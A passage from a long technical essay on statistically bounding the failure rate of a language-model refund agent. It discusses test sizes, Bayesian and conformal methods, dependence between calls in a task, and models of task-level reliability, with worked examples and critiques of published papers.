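Bishop and Povyakalo apply this to 3,000 tests in five classes, the smallest with six tests. If real use matches the test mix, the bound is 0.1%. If the smallest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of real use, the formula gives a bound of 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests to that class keeps the bound at about 0.23% if any one class grows by ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests to every class (1,500 in all) keeps it at 0.1%.

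They also reject W. Ehrenberger's simpler formula, ln(1/α) · Σ hᵢ²/nᵢ, because its bound can be too low. In their example it gives about 0.6%, far below the exact 4.0%. The paper prints 0.2%, apparently because the calculation left out the factor ln(1/α) and used the old share for the largest class. The objection still holds with the corrected figure.

The method cannot bound the refund agent's ordinary failure rate, because 3,000 calls would produce about ten failures. It could bound level 4 failures, in which the model overpays by a large amount or pays the wrong person. Suppose the shop makes 2,700 test calls in class A, 240 in class B and 60 in class C, and sees no level 4 failure. The upper bound is 0.1% for the shop and 1% for the marketplace, because class C's share is ten times as large in the marketplace. In effect, only 300 of the 3,000 tests count for the marketplace: all 60 from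 class C, 90 from class B and 150 from class A.

A supplier can also use the formula in reverse, to plan a test that covers a whole set of profiles. Suppose it wants a 0.1% bound on level 4 failures for every buyer with at most 90% of calls in class A, 30% in class B and 20% in class C. It needs about 2,700, 900 and 600 test calls in the three classes, again with no level 4 failure. These 4,200 calls would cover the shop, the marketplace and the 80/10/10 mix that followed the prompt change, compared with 3,000 calls for the shop alone. Each buyer would only have to check from its own call counts that no class exceeds its limit.

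## How many test calls a claim needs

If each test call fails independently with probability p, then n calls all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Once n is large enough to push this below 5%, a model with a failure rate of p or more will rarely get through the test without a failure. A clean test then supports an upper bound of p with 95% confidence. The number of calls needed is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

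rounded up, or roughly 3/p when p is small. The test calls must come at random from real usage, and calls from the same conversation count for less because they are not independent.

The price depends mostly on who judges the responses. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) estimates the cost of testing several models. Its totals for GPT-4.1 work out to $0.0026 per call and $0.0024 per verdict from a model judge. The table uses these prices and an invented $1 for a clerk's verdict (two minutes at $30 an hour). In the fourth column, a clerk reviews only the responses that the judge flags, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones.

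| Bound to show | Calls without a failure | Calls and model verdicts | With a clerk reviewing the flags | Calls, with a clerk judging every response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $1.50 | $3 | $300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $15 | $30 | $3,003 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $150 | $300 | $30,034 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | $1,498 | $2,996 | $300,351 |

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a refund call that includes the whole policy and a long history has a much longer input than Mouzouni's test questions. But even at ten times these prices, the calls and model verdicts in the last row would cost about $15,000, a twentieth of the clerk's bill. If the judge also misses 5% of failures, the assessor needs about 5% more calls.

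### When some calls fail

A clean test is a harsh requirement. The refund agent fails on 0.33% of calls, well below 1%, but it gets through 299 calls without a failure only 37% of the time. An assessor can allow some failures in exchange for more calls. If k of n calls fail, the exact upper bound is the value of p for which k or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

Σ (n choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

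For example, 33 failures in 10,000 calls give an upper bound of 0.44%. Each test plan in the next table supports a bound of 1%.

| Failures allowed | Test calls | Chance that the refund agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 37% |
| 2 | 628 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 86% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 97% |

The assessor has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1%, so each plan on its own gives a pass at most 5% of the time. An assessor plans for 299 calls, sees one failure, and continues to 473 calls, where one failure is allowed. After a second failure, the assessor extends the test to 628 calls, and so on up to 1,049. The model now has six chances to pass, and the test ends the first time it does, so it passes about 13% of the time. With no limit on the number of calls, it would eventually pass.

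Discarding each failed test and starting again with 299 new calls is worse, because a model that fails 1% of calls then has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. An assessor who wants several chances to stop can divide the allowed 5% chance of a wrong pass among them. With six stopping points and equal shares, the first possible pass comes after 477 calls without a failure instead of 299.

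A team that changes the prompt after a failure has a new configuration, so it has to start counting test calls again. The new version may be worse than the old one, even if the change removed the cause of the last failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible harm from this has no upper limit. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure.

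### The price of covering every mix

All these tests assume that the test calls have the same mix of classes as the calls made in actual use. The next table shows how many more test calls a claim needs without this assumption, given three classes, a 1% bound on the failure rate and no failures in the test.

| Claim | Calls per class | Calls in total |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of calls fail under one known mix | In proportion to the mix | 299 |
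| At most 1% fail under any mix of the three classes | 299 | 897 |
| Three separate class bounds, all correct with 95% confidence | 408 | 1,224 |

The last two numbers differ because, when a class does badly, what the supplier publishes is different in the two cases. The requirements themselves are equivalent, since a failure rate of at most 1% in every class is the same as a failure rate of at most 1% under any mix.

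The any-mix claim is false only if at least one class fails on more than 1% of its calls, and the supplier makes the claim only if every class passes. For the supplier to make a false claim, the bad class would have to get through its own 299 calls without a failure, which happens less than 5% of the time. The other two classes can't raise that chance.

A data sheet gives a bound for each class regardless of the other classes' results. Suppose the true rate is slightly above 1% in all three classes. Each class then has nearly a 5% chance of a clean test, which would put a false bound on the sheet, and the chance of at least one false bound is about 14%. To keep that chance below 5%, the supplier allows each class a third of the total, or 1.67%, and needs 408 calls per class. With the same true rates, the any-mix claim would be wrongly certified only if all three classes passed by luck, which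 happens about once in 8,000 tests.

The extra 327 calls make the result more useful because buyers can weight the three bounds by their own shares to get a valid bound for their own mix. The data sheet also remains useful if the agent does poorly on one class. The refund agent fails on 8% of class C calls, so it has practically no chance of passing the any-mix test, but a data sheet could still show that it does well on plain requests.

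The number of test calls needed for an any-mix claim is proportional to the number of classes. With a hundred classes, it takes 29,900 calls to show a failure rate below 1%. With almost the same number, 29,956, the shop could show a failure rate below 0.01% for its own mix. Neither kind of claim covers changes within a class.

### An even chance of as many again

A confidence bound doesn't give the probability that the next calls will succeed. For that, an assessor needs Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. The uniform prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n calls without a failure, the probability that the next m calls also succeed is then

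(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

This is a special case of a formula from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. If m equals n, the result is just over one half. After 299 clean calls, the chance of another 299 clean calls is 50.1%, and the chance of no failures in a month with 10,000 refund calls is 2.9%.

Littlewood and Strigini derived the even chance for hours of operation, using a slightly different prior for complete ignorance. An assessor with no other evidence must therefore observe 10⁹ failure-free hours to have an even chance of another 10⁹. The alternative is to start with a strong belief. In one of their examples, an assessor who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 hours must more or less believe in the million hours from the beginning.

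It is also risky to replace an uncertain failure rate with its average. After 299 clean calls, the average failure probability for the next call is 1 in 301, or 0.33%. Raising the corresponding success rate to the power of 299 gives a 37% chance that the next 299 calls will also be clean, instead of the correct 50%. The result is too low because the true failure rate may be far below the average, and such low rates produce many of the long runs without failure.

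### The limits of testing

Testing is impractical for failure rates as low as the 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour required of airliners. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that requirement takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years on a thousand machines running day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, reached the same conclusion.

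Repairing faults during the test doesn't remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the test records of a command and control system whose programmers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Later repairs add little reliability because they mostly remove faults that rarely cause failures.

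Language model calls are easier to test than flight control because thousands can run at the same time. At the prices above, three billion calls with model verdicts would cost about $15 million, which a large supplier could afford. But a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of good responses would flag 15 million of them, and a single real failure among those 15 million would invalidate the claim. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that for software in general, faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now matter more.

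Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The two say they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence and money available. For the refund call, a bound of 0.01% seems practical and one of 0.001% expensive, at least if people have to judge most of the responses.

Experience in use can support claims of lower failure rates than tests before release can. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of telephone switches in the American Bell system, which had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. Building such a record takes many copies and years of use, so the first customers can't rely on it. It also can't rule out unexpected failures, such as the large outage the switches had on 15 January 1990.

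### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know more than the test results. They may know how earlier versions performed, how carefully the supplier works, or what an analysis of the surrounding program found. Such evidence is hard to turn into a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or a few beliefs and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

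*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) discusses the licensing of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the software in its main protection system. The regulators eventually accepted 10⁻³, partly because a simpler hardware system stood behind it. At one stage people seemed to argue that because they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ was cautious enough to treat as certain.

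To check this kind of reasoning, suppose an assessor believes with probability 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the failure rate is exactly y with probability 1 − x, and with probability x the component always fails. The probability that the next call fails is then at most

x + y − xy.

An assessor who is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵ can therefore claim only about 1%, which is ten times worse than 10⁻³. Almost all of that 1% comes from the assessor's doubt, so being equally confident in a lower rate would hardly help. An assessor can claim 10⁻³ only if their doubt is below one in a thousand.

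A single successful test rules out a component that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a failure rate low enough for the tests to have missed it but high enough to do harm. The next table applies this reasoning to level 4 failures of the refund agent, in which the model overpays by more than €50 or pays the wrong person. It shows the highest probability that the next call fails in this way, for an assessor who believes that the rate is at most 0.01%.

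| Test calls without such a failure | 50% confident in 0.01% | 90% confident in 0.01% | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.29% | 0.049% | 0.98% |
| 3,000 | 0.019% | 0.011% | 0.033% |

Most of the improvement after 100 calls comes from the stated belief rather than from the testing. Assessors therefore have to be able to defend that belief, and they can easily overrate a good record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its earlier uses. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a supplier's eight previous models all met the 0.01% limit, this gives 90% for the ninth, which would justify the third column of the table. But the formula assumes that the ninth model is no harder to get right than the others, and Littlewood and Strigini think such assumptions are probably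 optimistic. They also expect that a good record and a clean test together will usually raise confidence only moderately.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that good development practice is evidence for a different belief, that the program has no faults at all. That belief is reasonable for the routine that copies the order number into the payment, but it is hard to hold about a language model, because ordinary sampling leaves some probability on many wrong tokens.

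### HIP-LLM: borrowing evidence between classes

HIP-LLM, the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, is also Bayesian, but it models several groups of tasks together. It divides a model's uses into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. For each subdomain j of domain i, the assessor runs Nᵢⱼ tasks and counts Cᵢⱼ successes. The statistical model assumes that

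- the success rate θᵢⱼ of a subdomain comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, which all subdomains of the domain share;
- the shared distribution has a mean μᵢ and a strength νᵢ, where a high νᵢ means that the subdomains have similar success rates;
- μᵢ and νᵢ are themselves uncertain and have their own priors.

Results in one subdomain therefore affect the estimates for other subdomains in the same domain, but not in other domains. Statisticians call this partial pooling. For given μ and ν, a subdomain's estimated success rate is (C + μν)/(N + ν), as if the assessor had seen ν additional tasks with a success rate of μ.

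Pooling helps when a class has few tests, but it can hide a class's high failure rate. Suppose the shop treats refunds as a domain and its three message classes as subdomains, with μ at 99% and ν at 100. In a test of 60 class C calls, five fail. The observed failure rate is 8.3%, but the pooled estimate is 3.75%. The full method would also use the data to detect that the classes differ and would pool them less, though three classes provide little evidence for this.

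HIP-LLM lets the assessor give a range for each of the four numbers that determine the priors of μ and ν, rather than commit to a single prior. It tries many combinations and reports the lowest and highest results. The ranges can include beliefs that the assessor does not hold. In an example for an assessor who expects a success rate of 80% to 90%, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let one number run from 8 to 18 and another from 2 to 4. Combining 8 with 4 gives an expected success rate of only 67%.

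The method then weights the subdomains by the usage profile to get an overall success rate p. The probability that the next n tasks all succeed is pⁿ, which HIP-LLM averages over the remaining uncertainty about p. For the four models in the experiments, the expected probability of success was between about 80% and 87% for one task and fell quickly for longer runs.

There is little evidence so far that HIP-LLM improves on simpler methods. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested it on simulated data with a true success rate of 58.60%. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct usage profile, the simplest Bayesian method estimated 57.82%. HIP-LLM's estimates ranged from 57.38% to 58.16%, so some were closer to the true rate and others further from it. In the larger simulation, the published results for HIP-LLM contradict each other. With the correct profile, its median estimates run from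 57.84% to 57.97%, but its 90% interval, which should contain those medians, starts at 58.32%.

The experiments on real models also had failure rates of 9% to 58%, far above the refund agent's. With the standard settings, the prior expected failure rate is at least 7.7%. A shop that hopes to show a failure rate of 0.1% would need quite different priors, and nobody has tested the method in that range.

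### A reliability level from repeated answers

Mouzouni proposes a single reliability level for each combination of model and task, and describes it as a certificate with an exact guarantee. The assessor asks the model each question several times (ten in the main experiments), groups answers that mean the same, and picks the most frequent one. A person then checks this top answer for n questions. If c of them are correct, the reliability level is

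c / (n + 1).

For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 474 of 500 top answers were correct, so the level is 474/501, or 94.6%.

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers instead of a single one. The assessor chooses a target, such as 90%, and the n checked questions determine how many of the most frequent answers the set must include to contain a correct answer with at least that probability. The only requirement is that the checked questions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A random sample from one fixed source satisfies this. If the model often can't find the correct answer, no set of its own answers reaches the target. GPT-4.1's sets fell short of 90% on three of the five benchmarks.

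The guarantee holds for a target chosen beforehand, on average over all the sets of questions the assessor might have checked. The reliability level is instead computed from the results, as the highest target that the top answer alone would have met, so it is not a guarantee for the sample at hand. On average, the level is slightly below the top answer's true success rate because of the 1 added to n, but in any one test it is almost as likely to be too high as too low.

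Mouzouni states that the level and the success rate in later tests differ by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of questions. For 500 questions, that is 0.2 percentage points, but the published results show larger differences.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Reliability level of GPT-4.1 | Top answers correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 408 | 96.8% | 97.6% |
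| GSM8K (mathematics) | 500 | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 500 | 83.4% | 79.8% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 125 | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82 | 69.9% | 64.6% |

The level was too high on MMLU and HumanEval, by 3.6 and 5.3 points. Chance can explain both gaps, but an upper confidence bound is meant to allow for chance. Mouzouni suggests that 50 to 100 checks are enough. If all 100 top answers are correct, the reliability level is 99.0%, which suggests a failure rate of 1%, but the exact 95% upper bound is 2.95%.

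The level also applies to the most frequent of ten answers, while the refund agent uses the first answer it gets. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 was wrong 6.4% of the time with one answer and 4.6% with the most frequent of ten, so a shop that makes one call per decision can't use the level as a rate per call. It would have to check single responses, and then it might as well calculate the exact binomial bound from those checks.

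### Predicting failures too rare to see

A supplier who can run only 1,000 test calls may want to know about failures that occur once in a million. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from the model's probabilities instead of counting them. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with a particular harmful behaviour. The highest probability in the sample rises in a regular way as the number of queries increases, and they extrapolate this trend to much larger numbers of queries. They report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

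At the refund site, q(x) is one minus the probability of the correct tool call. If the provider reveals the model's token probabilities, and the correct call can take only one form, an assessor can calculate q(x) from a single run. Without them, the assessor has to run each message many times. Measuring a q(x) of 0.01% takes at least 10,000 calls per message, or ten million for 1,000 messages, whereas an ordinary test can show a bound of 0.01% with 29,956 calls in total.

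Such a forecast would work if the refund agent had a 0.01% chance of failing on every message. A test of 1,000 calls would probably show no failures, but the token probabilities would reveal the problem on the first message. The forecast would probably miss the same failure rate if all the failures fell on one message in 10,000, perhaps when a customer paid with a gift voucher. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none of these messages, in which case every measured q(x) is zero and so is the forecast.

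## When calls in one task are not independent

The formulas for test sizes assume that a failure on one call doesn't change the chance of failure on any other call. Calls in the same task usually violate this assumption. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

### Where the dependence comes from

Calls in one task concern the same case. If a customer has written eleven times about a half-paid refund, every call in her task has to take that history into account, and a model that misreads it once will probably misread it again. Engineers knew this pattern from conventional software long before language models. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that the inputs on which a program fails often lie close together. A control program whose inputs change gradually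 can enter a region of such inputs and fail several times before leaving it.

An earlier mistake can also stay in the input of later calls. If one call chooses the wrong order and a later call handles that order correctly, the later call has not failed, but the mistaken text in its input may make the model more likely to make a new mistake.

Calls in different tasks can fail together because they share a provider or a document. If someone uploads an outdated refund policy, every call that retrieves it may return the wrong refund amount until somebody notices. A provider's outage makes calls fail for all its customers at once.

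### The effective number of test calls

Statisticians describe dependence within groups by a correlation r. If one call in a task has failed, another call in that task fails with probability

p + r(1 − p).

With a failure rate p of 0.33% and an r of 0.2, this is about 20%, sixty times the average rate. If every task has m calls, n test calls give as precise an estimate of the failure rate as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

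independent calls. For 2,000 calls from 100 tasks of 20, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 2,000 calls count as about 417.

The value of r depends on how much tasks differ. Suppose all 20 calls in each of the refund agent's tasks fall in one input class, and calls within a class fail independently. Then r is the variance of the class failure rates between tasks, divided by p(1 − p). This gives r = 0.038, so the 2,000 calls count as about 1,160 independent calls. An r of 0.2 would need another cause, such as large differences within a class or mistakes that lead to more mistakes.

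Testing more calls from the same tasks soon stops helping. With an r of 0.2, 100 tasks can never count as more than 500 independent calls, however many calls each task contains.

### Sampling and analysing by task

The best remedy is to take fewer calls from more tasks. If the shop has recorded the inputs of 2,000 tasks, it can test one randomly chosen call from each, which costs no more than testing 20 calls from each of 100 tasks. The assessor shouldn't always take the first call, because first calls have no history. If tasks differ in length, the assessor should weight each result by the number of calls in its task.

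A new model has to run whole tasks to produce its own histories, but the assessor doesn't have to judge every response. When r is 0.2, judging five random calls in each of 100 tasks gives as much information as judging 278 independent calls. Judging all 20 calls in each task would take four times as much work and give only 1.5 times as much information.

The analysis should also treat the task as the unit. The assessor counts the failures in each task and calculates the standard error from the variation between tasks. Suppose 2,000 calls from 100 tasks include seven failures, an estimated rate of 0.35%. The standard error is 0.13 percentage points if the failures come from seven different tasks, but 0.35 points, as large as the estimate, if they all come from one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues cite similar work by E. Miller on benchmarks, where several questions may belong to one group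 and ignoring the groups makes results look too precise.

A test without failures shows no variation between tasks, so this calculation fails. The assessor can instead bound the share of tasks with at least one failure, which the failure rate per call can't exceed if all tasks have the same number of calls. If 100 tasks run without a failure, this share is at most 2.95% with 95% confidence, and so is the failure rate per call. Treating the 2,000 calls in those tasks as independent would give a bound of 0.15%. The 2.95% bound holds for any dependence between calls within a task, but it requires the tasks to be independent of one another.

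That assumption is doubtful because a single incident can make many calls fail. Suppose that on one day in a hundred, a wrong policy document makes 20% of refund calls fail. This adds 0.2 percentage points to the long-run failure rate, but an assessor who runs every test on a single day has a 99% chance of missing it. The tests therefore have to cover many days. Even after 30 days without an incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of days with incidents is 9.5%.

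### Claims that do not assume independence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let an assessor doubt independence without having to know the true dependence. They use a model by J. Klotz with two unknowns. One is the failure rate x, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed directly by another. Tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger. The probability that n tests all succeed is

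(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

A model that fails on 1% of calls has a 5% chance of making 299 independent calls without a failure. If half its failures are followed by another failure, the chance rises to 22%. If λ is 1, every call repeats the first result, so the chance is 99% however long the test is.

The assessor states a prior for the failure rate, a probability that the tests are positively correlated, and a probability that they are negatively correlated (failures tend to alternate with successes). Salako and Zhao's theorem gives the lowest confidence in an upper bound on the failure rate, consistent with these inputs, after n tests without a failure. In the worst case, the tests are positively correlated when the failure rate exceeds the bound, which makes a system with such a rate more likely to pass.

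As clean tests accumulate, this lowest confidence rises to a peak and then falls to zero. Salako and Zhao prove that the fall occurs whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability above zero, while the probability of negative correlation makes almost no difference. Their prior is continuous over failure rates, so a rate of exactly zero has zero probability.

A simplified, invented example shows why. An assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the refund call's rate of severe failures is 0.01% and a 50% chance that it is 1%. The doubting assessor assigns 5 percentage points of the second 50% to the case where the rate is 1% and λ equals 1.

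| Tests without a failure | Confidence in 0.01%, independence certain | Confidence in 0.01%, with the 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 73% | 70% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.05% |

Even a model with a failure rate of 0.01% would almost certainly fail at least once in 100,000 independent calls, so if none fails, perfectly correlated tests become the better explanation. In practice, the assessor should suspect the test itself. Salako and Zhao mention two possible faults, test cases that are too easy and an oracle that misses failures. Planting some failures would show whether the oracle detects them.

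In their later paper, Salako and Zhao find two ways to keep confidence from falling to zero. One is to allow that the software may have no faults. If an assessor assigns a probability of 70% to that and 5% to positive correlation, confidence in a low bound on the failure rate levels off at about 93%. The assumption that there may be no faults suits a simple reactor protection system better than a language model.

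The other way is to observe some isolated failures. A failure followed by a success rules out a λ of 1, so confidence can approach certainty as successes accumulate. Each extra failure requires much more testing, and consecutive failures require even more. The refund call's 33 failures in 10,000 calls would therefore rule out a λ of 1 if they are scattered. Klotz's model accounts for dependence only on the previous test, so it can't represent failures that return every day at busy hours.

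### The effect on whole tasks

Clustered failures weaken the evidence, but at a given failure rate per call they let more tasks succeed. If the refund agent's 20 calls all fall in one input class, the probability that they all succeed is

0.90 × 0.999²⁰ + 0.08 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.02 × 0.92²⁰ = 95.1%.

If calls were independent and failed at the average rate of 0.33%, 93.6% of tasks would have no failed call. In both cases, 1,000 tasks contain about 66 failed calls, but these fall in 64 tasks when calls are independent and in only 49 when the calls in a task share a class. The 20 tasks in class C contain 32 of the failures, and only about four of those tasks have none. A second failure does no further harm to a task that has already failed, and for the same reason it gives an assessor little new information about other tasks.

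The next table shows both effects. Its figures for an r of 0.2 come from the beta-binomial model, which draws each task's failure rate from a beta distribution.

| Dependence within a task | 20-call tasks without a failure | Independent calls that 2,000 test calls are worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 2,000 |
| All calls in one input class (r = 0.038) | 95.1% | About 1,160 |
| r = 0.2 | 97.5% | 417 |
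| All calls in a task succeed or fail together (r = 1) | 99.7% | 100 |

The difference is larger at the marketplace, where more cases are difficult. With an average failure rate of 1.95%, 67.4% of tasks would have no failure if calls were independent, compared with 77.3% if the calls in each task shared a class.

Dependence between calls can't make the result here much worse than it would be if the calls were independent. The share of 20-call tasks with a failure can't exceed 20 times the failure rate per call, or 6.6%, so at least 93.4% succeed. The rate used must be the true average over all the calls that occur in tasks. If the assessor has measured a lower rate on easier inputs, the limit will be wrong.

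### A hidden Markov study of long conversations

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues tried to measure dependence between a model's successive answers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in two long conversations each, one with reading questions from BoolQ and then RACE-H, and the other with data science problems from DS-1000 and then Python exercises from MBPP. They sent each question as a new message along with the whole conversation so far, which always fit within the model's limit. A program compared the reading answers with the correct ones and ran the code against tests.

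The researchers then fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequence of successes and failures. It assumes the conversation is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own success rates, and may move to another state after each question. A model with one state assumes independence. To choose the number of states, they fitted the model to the first 70% of each conversation and scored it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the remaining results. A less negative score is better, so a plus sign in the table marks an improvement over one state.

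| Conversation | Score with one state | Change with two states | Change with three | Change with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reading | −72.427 | +0.199 | +0.212 | +0.215 |
| Claude, coding | −21.539 | −1.581 | −1.508 | −1.411 |
| GPT-5.2, reading | −70.203 | −0.171 | −0.176 | −0.166 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.633 | +0.229 | +0.270 | +0.292 |

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues chose three states for Claude's reading conversation and GPT-5.2's coding conversation, because a fourth improved the score very little, and one state for the other two conversations. In Claude's reading conversation, the success rates in the three states were 0.950, 0.162 and 0.660, and the probability of staying in the same state for the next question was 94% to 98%. The distribution for Claude's reliability was wider than the one from HIP-LLM, which assumes independence. They conclude that ignoring dependence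 may lead to overconfident claims.

However, the evidence for dependence is weak. Going from one state to three improved the score for Claude's reading by 0.212, which means the three-state model gave the results a probability only 24% higher. In a simulation with strong dependence, the hidden Markov model beat HIP-LLM by 20.9, on a score about ten times as large. The held-out results probably came only from RACE-H, since BoolQ filled the first half of the conversation.

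Shuffling the results is a more direct check, because it destroys any dependence on order. If dependence had widened the interval, a full shuffle should have narrowed it, but the width of the 95% interval for Claude's reading rose from 0.218 to 0.228, and the mean hardly moved. On simulated independent data, the hidden Markov model also gave an interval almost six times as wide as HIP-LLM's. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from the model's additional unknowns.

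The three states are also hard to interpret. A success rate of 0.162 is worse than guessing on either reading test. The published transition probabilities imply that the conversation would spend about half its time in the best state and succeed on 69% of questions in the long run, but the reported reliability is 89%. Averaging over uncertain estimates for rarely visited states might explain the mismatch. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, because they built the conversations from benchmarks and real users don't ask hundreds of unrelated questions in a fixed order.

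### A model's own errors in its context

Experiments that insert mistakes into the history give better evidence, because they change one cause at a time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn gave the model a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An earlier error did not automatically make later turns wrong, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total.

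Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of earlier errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect after an error-free history but did worse after one containing errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest this may be because training rewards these models for success rather than for continuing the text, or because their earlier reasoning is removed from the history. They also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. This is only a rough indication, since the sample contained no successful runs and the classification was subjective.

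In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) report large effects in proprietary models too. They placed a wrong answer in the conversation as if the model had given it, then asked the same question again without correcting it. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they report performance drops of 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on coding. Asking the same question again resembles a retry more than the next step of a task, so these drops may overstate the effect on an agent's later calls. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents built on small models that repeated a call they had just seen fail. It attributes the repetition mainly to the wording of the failed call in the context, and notes that clearing the context also removes the explanation of what went wrong.

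Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent turns helped in their task. But an agent's mistakes also affect things outside the conversation. If the refund agent has paid €36 instead of €24, deleting the payment from its history means the next call has no record that the customer has €12 too much.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied what happens after an agent stores a wrong value. They stopped agents running on other models at 319 points where this had happened, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continue the task. With the history unchanged, these two models got 50% of the next few values right. When the researchers rewrote the history as if the agent had stored the correct value, the figure fell to 44%. It was 66% with a note that described the error and gave the correct value,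 and 51% with a note that had no useful content. The experiment shows that later accuracy depends on how the history describes the error, but it can't show how much an error raises the later failure rate, because the researchers did not compare these runs with runs free of mistakes.

Agents also recover from some mistakes on their own. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs with errors. The agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Recovery may not be the cause of this difference, because easier tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely.

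For the refund agent, suppose each call fails 0.33% of the time after a clean history and 10% of the time once the task contains a failure. Over tasks of 20 calls, the average failure rate per call is 0.63%. An assessor who tests only with error-free histories will report 0.33%, about half the rate in use. Yet 93.6% of tasks finish without a failure, because the higher rate applies only after a task has had one. A builder who put the average rate into the series formula would predict 88.2%. To avoid both mistakes, the assessor can run whole tasks and report separate rates for calls with and without an earlier failure in their history.

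## From calls to whole tasks: control flow, retries and votes

A builder who knows the failure rate at every call site still has to work out how often whole tasks fail. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ applies only to a fixed number of calls, but an agent may ask a customer one question or six, skip a step, or return to an earlier step when a photograph arrives. *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (Cheung, 1980) develops a way to calculate the reliability of programs with such branches and loops.

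### Cheung's model

In Cheung's model, component i works correctly with probability Rᵢ and then passes control to component j with probability Pᵢⱼ. If it fails, the whole run fails. Let xᵢ be the probability of getting from component i to the end without a failure. Then

xᵢ = Rᵢ · Σ Pᵢⱼxⱼ,

where x is 1 once the run has ended. Wang, Pan and Chen, in *Architecture-Based Software Reliability Modeling*, write the same model with a matrix M whose entries are RᵢPᵢⱼ. The solution uses the inverse of I − M, which equals I + M + M² + … and so adds up paths of every length, including those that go round a loop many times.

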